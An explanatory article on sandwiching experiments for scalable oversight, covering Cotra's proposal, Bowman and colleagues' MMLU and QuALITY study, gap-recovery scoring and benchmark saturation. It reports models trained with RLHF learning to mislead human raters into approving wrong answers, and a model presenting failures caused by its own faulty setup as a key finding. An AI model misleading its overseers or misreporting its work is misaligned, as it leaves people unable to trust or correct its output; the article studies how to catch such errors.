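# Sandwiching experiments: non-expert overseers, stronger models and expert ground truth

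## What is a sandwiching experiment, and what is it meant to test?

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts oversee an AI model that outperforms them on a task, and researchers grade the outcome using expert judgment or answers that experts have already settled. The name refers to the model's ability at the task, which falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021, and a team led by the AI company Anthropic first tested it a year later.

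Sandwiching experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems reliably even when the systems outperform their supervisors. Such a method cannot be graded on a system that surpasses every expert, because nobody would be qualified to mark the answers. In a sandwiching experiment, the model outperforms its non-expert supervisors, but experts who know the correct answers can grade the results.

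### Why human feedback runs out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a core step in training today's language models. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kinds they prefer. Usually a separate reward model learns to imitate the ratings and then does most of the grading, so it also learns the raters' mistakes. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observe that RLHF works very well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. As an example of where it stops working, they describe an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted and is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

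*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters in that position may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, or mark up a wrong answer because it looks convincing. The second error is probably more dangerous, since training then pushes the model towards being convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that this happens. The researchers trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were correct hardly more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted also rose, by up to 24 points on the reading questions and about 18 points on the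 programs. Some partly wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The models were small and the raters lacked time more than knowledge, so there is no reason to expect exactly the same figures elsewhere. But Wen and colleagues could count the mistaken approvals only because they had an answer key. Readers without a time limit had already determined the answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with tests, about 34 on average. If a system outperformed every expert, there would be no answer key, and nobody could tell the mistaken approvals from the correct ones.

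Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, faced this problem when they planned experiments on AI debate. They wanted a method for questions that have no other source of truth, where nobody can measure whether the method gave the right answer. They proposed starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. For example, two specialists in a field could argue before a layperson, with one of them assigned to lie. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, credit this essay with anticipating sandwiching.

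Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, their report of that first test, that elaborate oversight methods are often unnecessary and cumbersome on current systems, which also differ in many ways from the future systems that worry researchers most. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can still test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. One remedy they propose is the same as the sandwiching design of five years earlier, using tasks that an expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot, with the expert's evaluation as ground truth.

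### Cotra's proposal

Cotra started from the idea that some models were already "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they could potentially beat some sizeable group of people, such as paid online workers, at some kind of task. Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that she suspected it could give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a question about an illness may well be what a random internet user would write. This left a gap between the advice the model could give and the advice it did give. People who know less medicine than the model have to close that gap and find a way to tell whether they have closed it.

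She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, meaning tasks for which no simple program or formula can score an answer. She therefore set Go aside, despite its large capability gap (the difference in task performance between overseer and model). AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, beats every human player and probably makes moves that top professionals could not reliably recognise as good. But the rules determine who has won, and this automatic signal is enough to train the program to its full strength without anyone judging its moves. Health advice has no such signal, so training has to rely on human judgements, whose reliability is in doubt.

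Her recipe was to sandwich a model between a less capable and a more capable group of people, and then to work out how to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. She sketched three projects:

- **Coding.** Expert software engineers train a model, with demonstrations and feedback, to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot program, or could not solve the puzzles, then try to match that performance by some other process.
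- **Question answering.** Specialists train a model to give long answers in a field such as economics or physics. The people who try to match them know very little about the field.
- **Translation.** People fluent in English and French train the reference model. The overseers are fluent in one of the languages and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary.

Cotra expected the weaker group to need a combination of aids. Models might explain technical terms or find and summarise papers, and many people might each take a small piece of a question. The researchers might also learn to train the workers better and to separate their good judgements from noise. None of this could draw on the experts' knowledge, and Cotra asked that the procedure not depend on the researchers' own understanding of the subject either. She acknowledged that this makes little commercial sense, because a company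 that wants a good medical model would hire doctors to rate it.

The reason for the handicap is that the results may carry over to later models that surpass the best humans. Cotra argued that if the same aids work across several domains and skill levels, with no expert knowledge hidden inside them, there is no particular reason to think they would stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. One objection to this argument from analogy is that a superhuman system may differ from a well-read medical model in more than how much it knows.

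### Three roles, and what "misaligned" means here

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a definite design with three parties.

The *expert evaluators* have all the skill and knowledge they need to judge the work, and they judge it in good faith. Their verdicts are the expert ground truth. The overseers may not use any help from experts during the experiment, including anything experts have already written on the subject.

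The *model* has most or all of the skill the task requires but does not reliably apply it when someone simply asks.

The *non-expert overseers* understand the task and want it done well, but they lack the knowledge or other resources they would need to do it or check it unaided. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply the design to people commissioning websites from an AI. They stress that users also lack the time and attention to spell out what they want and to check long outputs.

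The description of the model depends on a distinction between capability and alignment, which Bowman and colleagues define operationally. A model is *capable* of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest amount of good data, can make it do the task well. It is *misaligned* if it is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when a user simply asks it to do the task. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of medical questions right when asked plainly. If a modest number of good worked examples raise that to 85%, the model already had the knowledge and was misaligned. If every such attempt leaves it at 60%, it probably lacks the knowledge, in which case no overseer can elicit it. "Misaligned" here does not imply that the model has a hidden aim or intends to deceive.

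A sandwiching experiment can fail to test an oversight method in two ways. If the model is incapable of the task, the overseers will fail whatever method they use, so their failure is not evidence about the method. If the model already gives its best answer to every plain question, the overseers' best policy is deference, which means accepting an answer because they cannot judge it, without any check that could expose an error. They will then score well without having overseen the model. In practice it is hard to prove that a model can do the task but doesn't already give its best answer when asked plainly. Bowman and colleagues admit that their direct evidence of misalignment was weak, and they inferred some misalignment from the fact that people working with the model did much better than the model alone.

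### The inner loop and the outer loop

The full version of the design has two nested loops. In the health advice example, clinicians are the experts and people without medical training are the overseers.

In the inner loop, the overseers try to get good advice out of the model. They might ask each question in many different wordings and accept only advice that the model gives every time with reasonable-sounding evidence. They might then train the model further on the accepted answers, find something suspicious in its new output and try again. They don't consult clinicians or medical textbooks. The loop ends when the overseers themselves are convinced that the model is giving satisfactory advice.

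The clinicians then review the advice for the first time and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. They might find that the overseers' model still recommends a debunked remedy. The remedy could appear in hundreds of places in the training text, and the model would recommend it consistently, so a consistency test would miss the error. The researchers change the method, and the overseers start again. This outer loop ends with a judgment on whether any method of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, on how often the method fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

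The overseers decide when to stop, so a sandwiching experiment tests whether their confidence is justified as well as whether their answers are right. A group that stops too early has failed even if its next attempt would have succeeded. Bowman and colleagues want people to be able to carry out the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, with no feedback from the outer loop, on a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. With a superhuman system, there would be no experts to check the final answers, and people would discover mistakes through their consequences. Every round of expert grading therefore gives the researchers information that the eventual users of the method will not have. After twenty such rounds on medical questions, a method's score on medical questions is weak evidence of how well it would work without that feedback, and it needs to be tested on a new subject.

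Few experiments run the full design. Bowman and colleagues simplified their own test by using a static model, which overseers can question but not retrain, and by replacing the live experts with multiple-choice questions whose answers were already known. They argue that success with a static model is nearly as informative as success with the full design, because the answers a person and a model reach together could later serve as training data.

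### How the overseer gets help

A sandwiching experiment tests an oversight protocol, the fixed procedure by which an overseer gets help and reaches a verdict. A few protocols recur in this literature.

In *chat*, the overseer questions the model freely and then decides. In *critique*, a model points out flaws in a piece of work, and the overseer uses those criticisms to judge the work. In *consultancy*, one model argues to the overseer for one answer, which the experimenters often assign at random so that it is right half the time. *Open consultancy* is the same, except that the model chooses which answer to argue for. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them.

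Whether or not debate works as an oversight method, it suits sandwiching because a debater on the wrong side of a question has to make the most persuasive case it can find for something false. Outside a debate, a helpful present-day model may seldom try to mislead anyone, so overseeing it is poor practice for overseeing a system that does. As Bowman and colleagues point out, debate gives the judge a realistic opponent even when the model is usually well-behaved.

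Any of these protocols would ultimately be used to train the stronger model on the overseer's verdicts, but most experiments don't include this training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) instead measure the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful the verdicts would be as a training signal.

### Reading the scores

An experiment with a static model usually has four arms: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model, and the expert. The expert arm is often a published figure and not a fresh measurement. Suppose that, on some set of medical questions, laypeople alone answer 50% correctly, the model alone 70%, laypeople with the model 74%, and experts 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

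Comparing the arms without assistance tests whether the model performs better than laypeople but worse than experts, as sandwiching requires. Experts beat laypeople by 40 points, so laypeople lack something the task needs. The model beats laypeople by 20 points, which is the capability gap. Experts beat the model by another 20 points, which reflects the errors that good oversight might catch.

Laypeople went from 50% to 74% with the model's assistance, so it helped them a good deal. Comparisons of this kind are common. Sophie Bridgers, in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, describes one for fact-checking, in which raters work with and without an AI assistant that is better at the job than they are and worse than experts. But a layperson who copied all of the model's answers would have gone from 50% to 70% without any oversight. The relevant comparison for oversight is between 74% and 70%, because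 it shows whether the person improved on the model's own answers.

That comparison is hard to win. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI was stronger than the person, the pair typically fell short of the AI. (The average deficit did not show up in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately, so the pattern may be weaker for recent systems.)

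To put results from different tasks on one scale, researchers can compute the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{assisted} - \text{baseline}}{\text{expert} - \text{baseline}}$$

A share of 1 means that the overseers reached expert performance, and 0 means that they did no better than the baseline. The formula adapts one that Burns and colleagues devised for a related experiment with no people in it, where a weak model labels the training data for a strong one. Their baseline is the weak model's own performance, and their ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also sets out. In a sandwiching experiment the expert supplies the ceiling, but the baseline is open to choice, and there are two natural candidates. With the invented numbers above, the unaided layperson gives

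$$\frac{74-50}{90-50} = \frac{24}{40} = 60\%,$$

while the better of the layperson and the model, which here is the model, gives

$$\frac{74-70}{90-70} = \frac{4}{20} = 20\%.$$

The same result reads as a solid success or as a marginal one. Other possible scores for the assisted laypeople make the problem plainer:

| Assisted score | Share, baseline is the person alone (50%) | Share, baseline is the better of person and model (70%) |
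|---|---|---|
| 66% | 40% | −20% |
| 70% (the same as copying every answer) | 50% | 0% |
| 74% | 60% | 20% |

At 66%, the laypeople have turned more of the model's right answers wrong than wrong answers right, yet measured against the person-alone baseline they still close two fifths of the gap. A claim about oversight should therefore use the better of the person's and the model's solo scores as its baseline. The person-alone score has a narrower use in debate, or in consultancy with assigned answers, where the judge never sees which answer the model itself would give and so can't copy it. Even there, anyone who wanted the answer in practice could have asked the model directly.

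The stricter baseline makes the result noisier. On 100 questions, a score of 74% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a 4-point lead over the model could easily be luck. The problem gets worse as the model improves. If the model alone scored 88% and the experts 90%, the formula would divide by 2 points, so one more correct answer out of 100 would change the share by 50 percentage points.

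## Which tasks make a fair test?

A fair test needs a task on which the model falls clearly short of the experts, since otherwise an overseer has almost nothing to correct. The model's answers must also be hard enough to check that overseeing it takes a special method. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Daniel Ziegler responded to Cotra's proposal by listing what a good sandwiching project needs.

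### Ziegler's criteria

He began with an *aligned metric*, a trustworthy measure of success that comes from experts or from some other source of ground truth.

The project also needs a model that can do the task better than the people supervising it. A plain test score may understate what a model can do, so Ziegler suggested training a model directly on the aligned metric to see how well it can perform, though that could be expensive.

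Ziegler's next requirement was *headroom*. Baseline methods, such as training on the overseers' own ratings, should fall well short of the best possible result, mainly because of a poor training objective rather than a lack of ability. He would accept a task on which a larger model does better if a better objective would also bring a large gain at the same model size. He preferred tasks on which larger models do no better, or level off far below what is possible, because he expected the future problem to look more like that.

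Finally, he wanted a *natural plan of attack*, a simple method with a real chance of making the model better than its overseers. He would allow some tailoring to the subject, and even methods that researchers know will stop working on stronger models. He put less weight than Cotra on "fuzzy" tasks and on aids that carry over between domains.

Ziegler then graded an example of his own. A model reads a document that nearly fills its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Each overseer sees only short snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and has to supervise the model's answers to questions about the whole document. Ziegler gave the example 5 out of 5 for its metric, since people who read the full document can judge whether an answer is right. He gave it 3 for the model, which beats the overseers only because an artificial rule stops them from reading the full document.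 He gave it 2 for headroom because he expected a larger model to be one of the best ways to improve the score.

The plan of attack, which came from William Saunders, scored 4. It uses three models. The first learns to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, the second searches the whole text for the quotation the first is most likely to accept as support, and the third picks the answer with the best support. Ziegler thought this could fail because it may take several steps of reasoning to see that a passage matters at all, and because a genuine quotation can mislead out of context.

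He also worried about finding suitable questions. Overseeing the answer is too easy if a single passage settles the question, but if the answer depends on many passages, the model may not be able to answer correctly either.

### Four ways to make the gap

In Ziegler's example, the capability gap comes from hiding text. Experimenters can also limit the overseers' time or recruit people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill.

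**Missing knowledge.** Laypeople who supervise answers about immunology or tax law lack the relevant facts, like a patient with a doctor or a minister with a technical adviser, but they can follow an argument once they have those facts. Chat suits this gap because an overseer can ask for definitions and small facts one at a time and compare the replies. Debate also suits it because each side has a reason to mention facts that the other left out. Both protocols have trouble with invented facts, which a layperson often cannot tell from real ones. These tasks also don't test cases where nobody has the knowledge. Immunology has textbooks, but a system that surpasses every expert might rely on concepts that no person has yet formed.

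**Missing skill.** Conversation does less to make up for a missing skill. Someone who cannot program may read a clear explanation of a function and still have no idea whether the function works. Cotra's coding project has this gap, and *AI alignment prize suggestion*, which proposes a reward for whoever demonstrates a true sandwiching project, uses the same project as its example. The real-world counterpart is a company that runs AI-written software that none of its staff can understand. Critique is a natural protocol here because overseers judge one alleged fault instead of the whole program. They can also run the program and watch what it does, which makes code easier to check than something like a ten-year plan for a power grid, which nobody can run to see whether it fails.

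A time limit puts overseers in the position of a competent reviewer who has more AI output than hours to read it, which is already a common problem at work. Wen and colleagues tested raters this way. Protocols that direct attention should help most here, such as a critique that points to the weakest paragraph. Time limits are convenient for experimenters because the same kind of people can supply the ground truth when given more time. But for the same reason, these experiments don't test whether people can oversee work they can't understand, since these overseers would understand everything with another hour.

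Tasks with **hidden text** create an information gap by letting the model read material that the overseer cannot. The overseer would understand the material if allowed to see it. A similar gap arises when a model has read a company's entire email archive and a manager sees only its summary. Debate is the obvious protocol, since an opponent who has read the same material can quote the passage that the other side suppressed.

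Ziegler expected artificial limits on time and text to weaken the analogy with superhuman models, but thought they would still be instructive. A lack of skill probably best imitates the future problem, because more time or fuller access to the material would not remove it. It is also one of the more expensive gaps to study, since grading requires skilled people. Hiding text from overseers is cheap and easy to control, but it has a further weakness.

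### When one quotation settles the question

Suppose a judge has to decide why a spaceship captain in a story turned back, but cannot read the story. The choices are a mutiny, a fuel shortage, an illness and an order from home. One debater argues for the mutiny at length and with some skill. The other quotes a sentence in which the captain looks at the fuel gauge and changes course, and the experiment's software confirms that the sentence is in the story. The judge can now answer correctly without deciding which debater reasons better.

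A verified quotation gives the judge a piece of the story that neither debater can forge. The judge could understand the story and only lacked access to it, so each quotation supplies part of what was missing. The experiment may then measure how well debaters find the decisive line, instead of how well a judge sees through a bad argument, as intended. This matters because some of the clearest gains from debate come from experiments in which judges could not read the story.

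Quotation helps much less when the overseer lacks a skill. An overseer checking a program can already see the code, and a critic who quotes line 40 doesn't show whether that line is wrong. Quotation also helps little with questions that no single passage decides, such as what a story's message is. Experimenters can measure how much of a result comes from quoting by adding an arm in which judges see the verified quotations without any arguments. If these judges do as well as those who also see the arguments, the arguments added nothing.

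The problem is milder when overseers can see the text but have little time to read it. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the story stayed on the overseers' screens, and one participant found that the most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quotation and check it against the story. That participant could also read the sentences around the quotation, which a judge without access to the story cannot do.

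### MMLU and QuALITY

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions that recur in later work, each with four options per question.

MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a collection of 15,908 exam questions in 57 subjects, including nutrition, religion and international law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020. Many questions come from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Most people would score below experts mainly because they know less, though questions that need calculation also test skill. The usual expert figure, 90%, is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score. As far as Bowman and colleagues knew, nobody before them had asked human participants to answer the questions.

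QuALITY tests reading comprehension on short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. An educated adult with fluent English can answer the questions after a careful reading, and published human accuracy without a time limit is 93.5%. Experimenters therefore have to create the gap in knowledge by limiting access to the story. Bowman and colleagues allowed 5 minutes per question with the story on screen, while in many debate experiments the judge cannot see the story at all. These setups test different things, so researchers should not pool their results. The dataset's creators found that people given only 45 seconds with a story could not answer reliably, even with strong incentives, so a keyword search or two is evidently not enough.

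The gap on both tasks depended on who took part. Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants on each task because that person had outscored the model when working alone.

### GPQA

Many exam questions can be answered with a few minutes of web searching, so MMLU is a fair test only if overseers stay off the web. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues wrote GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, so that overseers could be allowed to search. They wanted it partly for oversight research, and Samuel Bowman, who had led the first sandwiching experiment, was a coauthor.

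Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field tried to answer them and suggested revisions. People with comparable training in a different field then attempted the questions with free use of the web. Rein and colleagues report that the experts answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. The non-experts scored 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

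This gap is unusually good for a sandwiching experiment because the non-experts were clever, well trained and free to look things up, yet did little better than chance. The expert figure is a weak point. If a third of the experts' answers disagree with the key, the ground truth depends heavily on the person who wrote each question, and errors in answer keys are a problem in themselves.

Most current scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page from a company that tests models, these are the questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts got right. This selection widens the gap between experts and non-experts, but it also distorts the human scores, because the same answers were used to pick the questions and to score the people. A new group of experts would probably do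 somewhat worse on Diamond than the validators did, and new non-experts somewhat better.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another leaderboard, lists 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond. The 34% for non-experts cannot be right for that subset, because if at most one of three non-experts answered each question correctly, their average is at most 33.3%.

### Guessing, leaks and easy checks

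With four options, someone who knows nothing scores 25%. Suppose that a person knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. The expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{4s-1}{3}.$$

On this model, the non-experts, who scored 34% on GPQA, knew about 12% of the answers, and the experts, who scored 65%, knew about 53%.

Blind guessing does not bias the share of the gap recovered, because it transforms every score in the same linear way and so cancels out of the ratio. But it shrinks each difference between arms by a quarter, which makes a small gain harder to tell from luck.

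Elimination causes more trouble, because it depends on how the wrong options look. One sample question on the Vals AI page gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart clearly. The proper solution uses the uncertainty principle, which gives the shorter-lived state an energy spread of just under a millionth of an electronvolt. But the correct option is also the largest, so anyone who assumes that bigger differences are easier to see will get it right. Outside an exam, overseers don't get four answers with a guarantee that one is correct.

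The questions may also be in the model's training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists such contamination among the causes of inflated scores. In a sandwiching experiment, contamination can inflate the model's solo score and also penalise good oversight. A model that has memorised the right answer may still give a poor derivation of it, and an overseer who spots the flaw and rejects the answer is marked wrong. Bowman and colleagues raised a milder concern. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect received some training in the task it was helping with, whereas oversight will matter most on work unlike anything in training. Using questions written after the model's training data was collected prevents memorised answers, but the model will still be familiar with the type of task.

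Some answers are also much easier to check than to produce. In another sample question on the Vals AI page, 1 in 400 people has a cancer caused by a recessive gene variant, and the task is to find the proportion who carry the variant without being at risk. If the variant's frequency is $q$, then $q^2 = 1/400$ and $q = 1/20$, so the carriers make up $2 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{19}{20} = \frac{38}{400}$ of the population. Many people who could not have set this up themselves can check the solution without trusting the model, by looking up the formula and redoing the arithmetic.

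An overseer who verifies an easily checked answer has overseen the model properly. But a high score on such questions is little evidence about answers that are hard to check, such as a claim that a large program has no security hole. Experimenters can find out how much easy checking contributes by showing overseers worked solutions for both right and wrong answers. If overseers can tell the right ones from the wrong ones using a reference book and no further help from a model, the task hardly needs an oversight protocol.

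### Where the order still holds

A question set can also *saturate*, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI reports that evaluations designed to last for years now saturate in months. This is a serious problem for sandwiching, because the whole design depends on the model's ability falling between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

Frontier models no longer fall between non-experts and experts on MMLU, because they now meet or exceed the human level there, according to Stanford HAI. The same is probably true of QuALITY, since 5,000 words is a short text for a current model.

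GPQA was useful for sandwiching for less than three years. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, 96.3% on Diamond. On the Vals AI leaderboard, the top score in September 2026 was 95.45%, for a Google model from February, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases because it has saturated. Models now score above the experts, not between the non-experts and the experts. If the experts score 74% and the model 96%, the denominator in the share of gap recovered is negative and the result is meaningless. The answer key can still expose mistakes, but a model at 95% makes only about ten mistakes on the 198 questions, too few to compare one protocol with another.

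Researchers can choose an older model that still scores between non-experts and experts. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about 50% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, well above skilled non-experts and below experts. Such an experiment is cheap and sound, but it tests people against the mistakes and persuasiveness of a system that is more than two years old. Researchers can also assign a strong model to argue for wrong answers. This supplies as many errors as they want, but these deliberate errors may not resemble the ones the model makes by itself.

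The remaining option is to look for tasks on which experts still beat the best models. One is the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that top players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest setting, while the best model wins 20%. The model could still improve a lot, but the game itself shows whether a run was won, so Cotra's objection to Go applies here too.

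Epoch's own office work is a better candidate. Mantell and Stewart describe a study from October 2026 in which the group gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and writing a short report. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Experienced staff know what good work looks like on these tasks, and Epoch held the output to the standards it sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected any of these pieces, or sent it back for revision, if a colleague had handed it in. In a repeat with newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top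 Epoch's general capability index.

One failure from the October study shows the kind of error an overseer would have to catch. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues recognised that the set-up was at fault. A layperson with the finished write-up would see a plausible result, and to find the error would need to know what to ask for, perhaps the raw output of a failed run.

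Epoch did not run a sandwiching experiment, and it is not known whether these tasks meet two of Ziegler's criteria. Nobody measured how laypeople do on them, although most would surely do worse than the models. It is also unclear whether the models could have done better with good supervision or lacked the judgement. Mollick (2026), who tried Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 before its release, describes it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as often expert but well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The model may therefore surpass the expert in some parts of a single piece of work and fall short in others, so an experiment would have to grade the parts separately.

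The models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended ones that call for judgement. Epoch had already dropped one simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Models therefore still fall between non-experts and experts mainly on the fuzzy tasks that Cotra wanted to study, which have no answer key and require skilled people to grade every result by hand.

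## What did the first question-answering experiment find?

In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard multiple-choice questions better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone. The participants had only a chat window, which the researchers described as a trivial baseline for scalable oversight. The researchers wanted to find out whether sandwiching was practical, which required tasks that careful people do badly on without help and much better on when they can question a model.

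### How the experiment worked

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten participants, five for MMLU and five for QuALITY. It paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model, then 100 different ones without the model or any other outside help.

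The screen showed a chat window, the question with its four options, and a five-step confidence scale from 25% (a blind guess) to certainty. The software did not pass the question to the model, so participants decided what to ask. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's memory but left it on the participant's screen. MMLU questions had no time limit. On QuALITY, the model received the whole story at the start. Participants had five minutes, after which the software submitted their selected option.

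In the QuALITY instructions, participants read that they would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they simply asked the assistant for the answers, and were challenged to reach 80% or 90%. The overseer of a real system would seldom know its error rate, because measuring it requires an answer key.

The experiment used a static model and existing answer keys, so nobody retrained the model on the participants' conclusions, and no lawyer or psychologist read what the model had told the participants. The answer keys covered only the chosen option, so a participant who picked the right one for a bad reason got full credit.

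The researchers also departed from the full design by showing participants the correct answer after every question, so that they could see which tactics worked and would try more of them. Bowman and colleagues did not expect one answer to help with the next question, because the topics varied so widely. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Participants could still have learned quickly, since something discovered within the first ten questions, such as that the model is bad at arithmetic, would barely show up in a comparison of the two halves.

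### The scores

The researchers tested the model alone in three settings. In the plain setting, they gave it the question and took the option it rated most likely. In the second, used only for MMLU, they put five solved questions before the question. In the third, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, then answered based on the version that a reward model scored highest. On MMLU, this setting also included the five solved questions. The researchers also combined the participants' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers.

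| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

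On both tasks, a person with the model beat the model's best setting by about 10 points.

The capability gap on MMLU was small. Without solved examples, the model scored 57.2%, the same as the average unassisted person. It scored higher when given solved examples, but the researchers call that setting somewhat artificially strong because the examples' answers came from experts. Even then, the model only matched the vote of four unassisted people. On QuALITY the gap was much wider, and voting barely improved the unassisted people's results, probably because none of them had time to read the story.

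Bowman and colleagues did not calculate a share of the gap recovered, but it follows from their figures:

| Baseline | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 18.2 / 32.8 = 55% | 28.2 / 44.9 = 63% |
| Model's best setting | 9.8 / 24.4 = 40% | 9.9 / 26.6 = 37% |

By the stricter measure, the participants closed a little under two fifths of the gap between the model and the experts on one task and two fifths on the other.

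Both expert figures should be read with caution. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, bases its estimate of 89.8% on the 95th percentile of real exam takers where that is known, and on an educated guess where it isn't. The stricter share on MMLU would be 51% if the true figure were 85%, and 33% if it were 95%.

The QuALITY figure was measured. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had three people read each story without a time limit, and their majority vote was correct on 93.5% of 367 questions. The fairest comparison is therefore with the assisted participants' vote, which was 86.0% accurate. That vote closes 72% of the gap between the model's best setting and the careful readers, with only five minutes per person, and is perhaps the most impressive result in the experiment.

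The MMLU paper also reports that unspecialised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. Bowman's team seem to have missed this, since they thought they were the first to test people on MMLU. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, 34.5% means knowing about 13% of the answers, and 57.2% means knowing about 43%. The Surge participants lacked expertise in most of the subjects, but they already knew a good deal.

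### Confidence

Access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. This improved their calibration on QuALITY, where they had been underconfident working alone. With the model, their confidence almost matched their accuracy of 76.8%. On MMLU, they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

Errors can cancel out in an average, so the researchers also measured calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, took the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences. With the model, this error fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

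The most confident answers are more worrying. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%. If that confidence were justified, about one of the 84 answers would be wrong, but about 16 (19%) were. On QuALITY, the vote reached the maximum on 89 questions and got about 11 (12%) of them wrong. The MMLU vote got 22 questions wrong, so almost three quarters of its errors came with the highest possible confidence. Anyone who accepted the confident answers and sent only the doubtful ones to an expert would have missed most of the mistakes.

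The voting formula explains part of this. For each option, it multiplies the probabilities the participants gave, so three people who are each 80% sure of the same option produce a combined confidence above 99%. That would be reasonable if they had reached their views independently, but they had all questioned the same model, so one plausible falsehood could mislead all of them.

### How participants questioned the model

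On MMLU, participants typed an average of about 11 messages per question and reset the conversation twice. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and small facts before asking for help with the whole question, which kept them from settling too early on a wrong answer.

One published conversation combines several of these tactics. In the question, a widower sells farmland under a deed that requires future plots to be at least two acres and allows only single-family houses on them. The participant had to say whether this restriction was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant.

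The participant first described the deed without giving the options, and the model called the restriction a "restrictive covenant", which was not one of them. After a reset, the participant asked what each of the three kinds of covenant meant, and then which of them would cover a limit on plot size. The model chose the negative covenant. The participant reset again, gave the model the full question with all four options, and got the same answer, which was correct.

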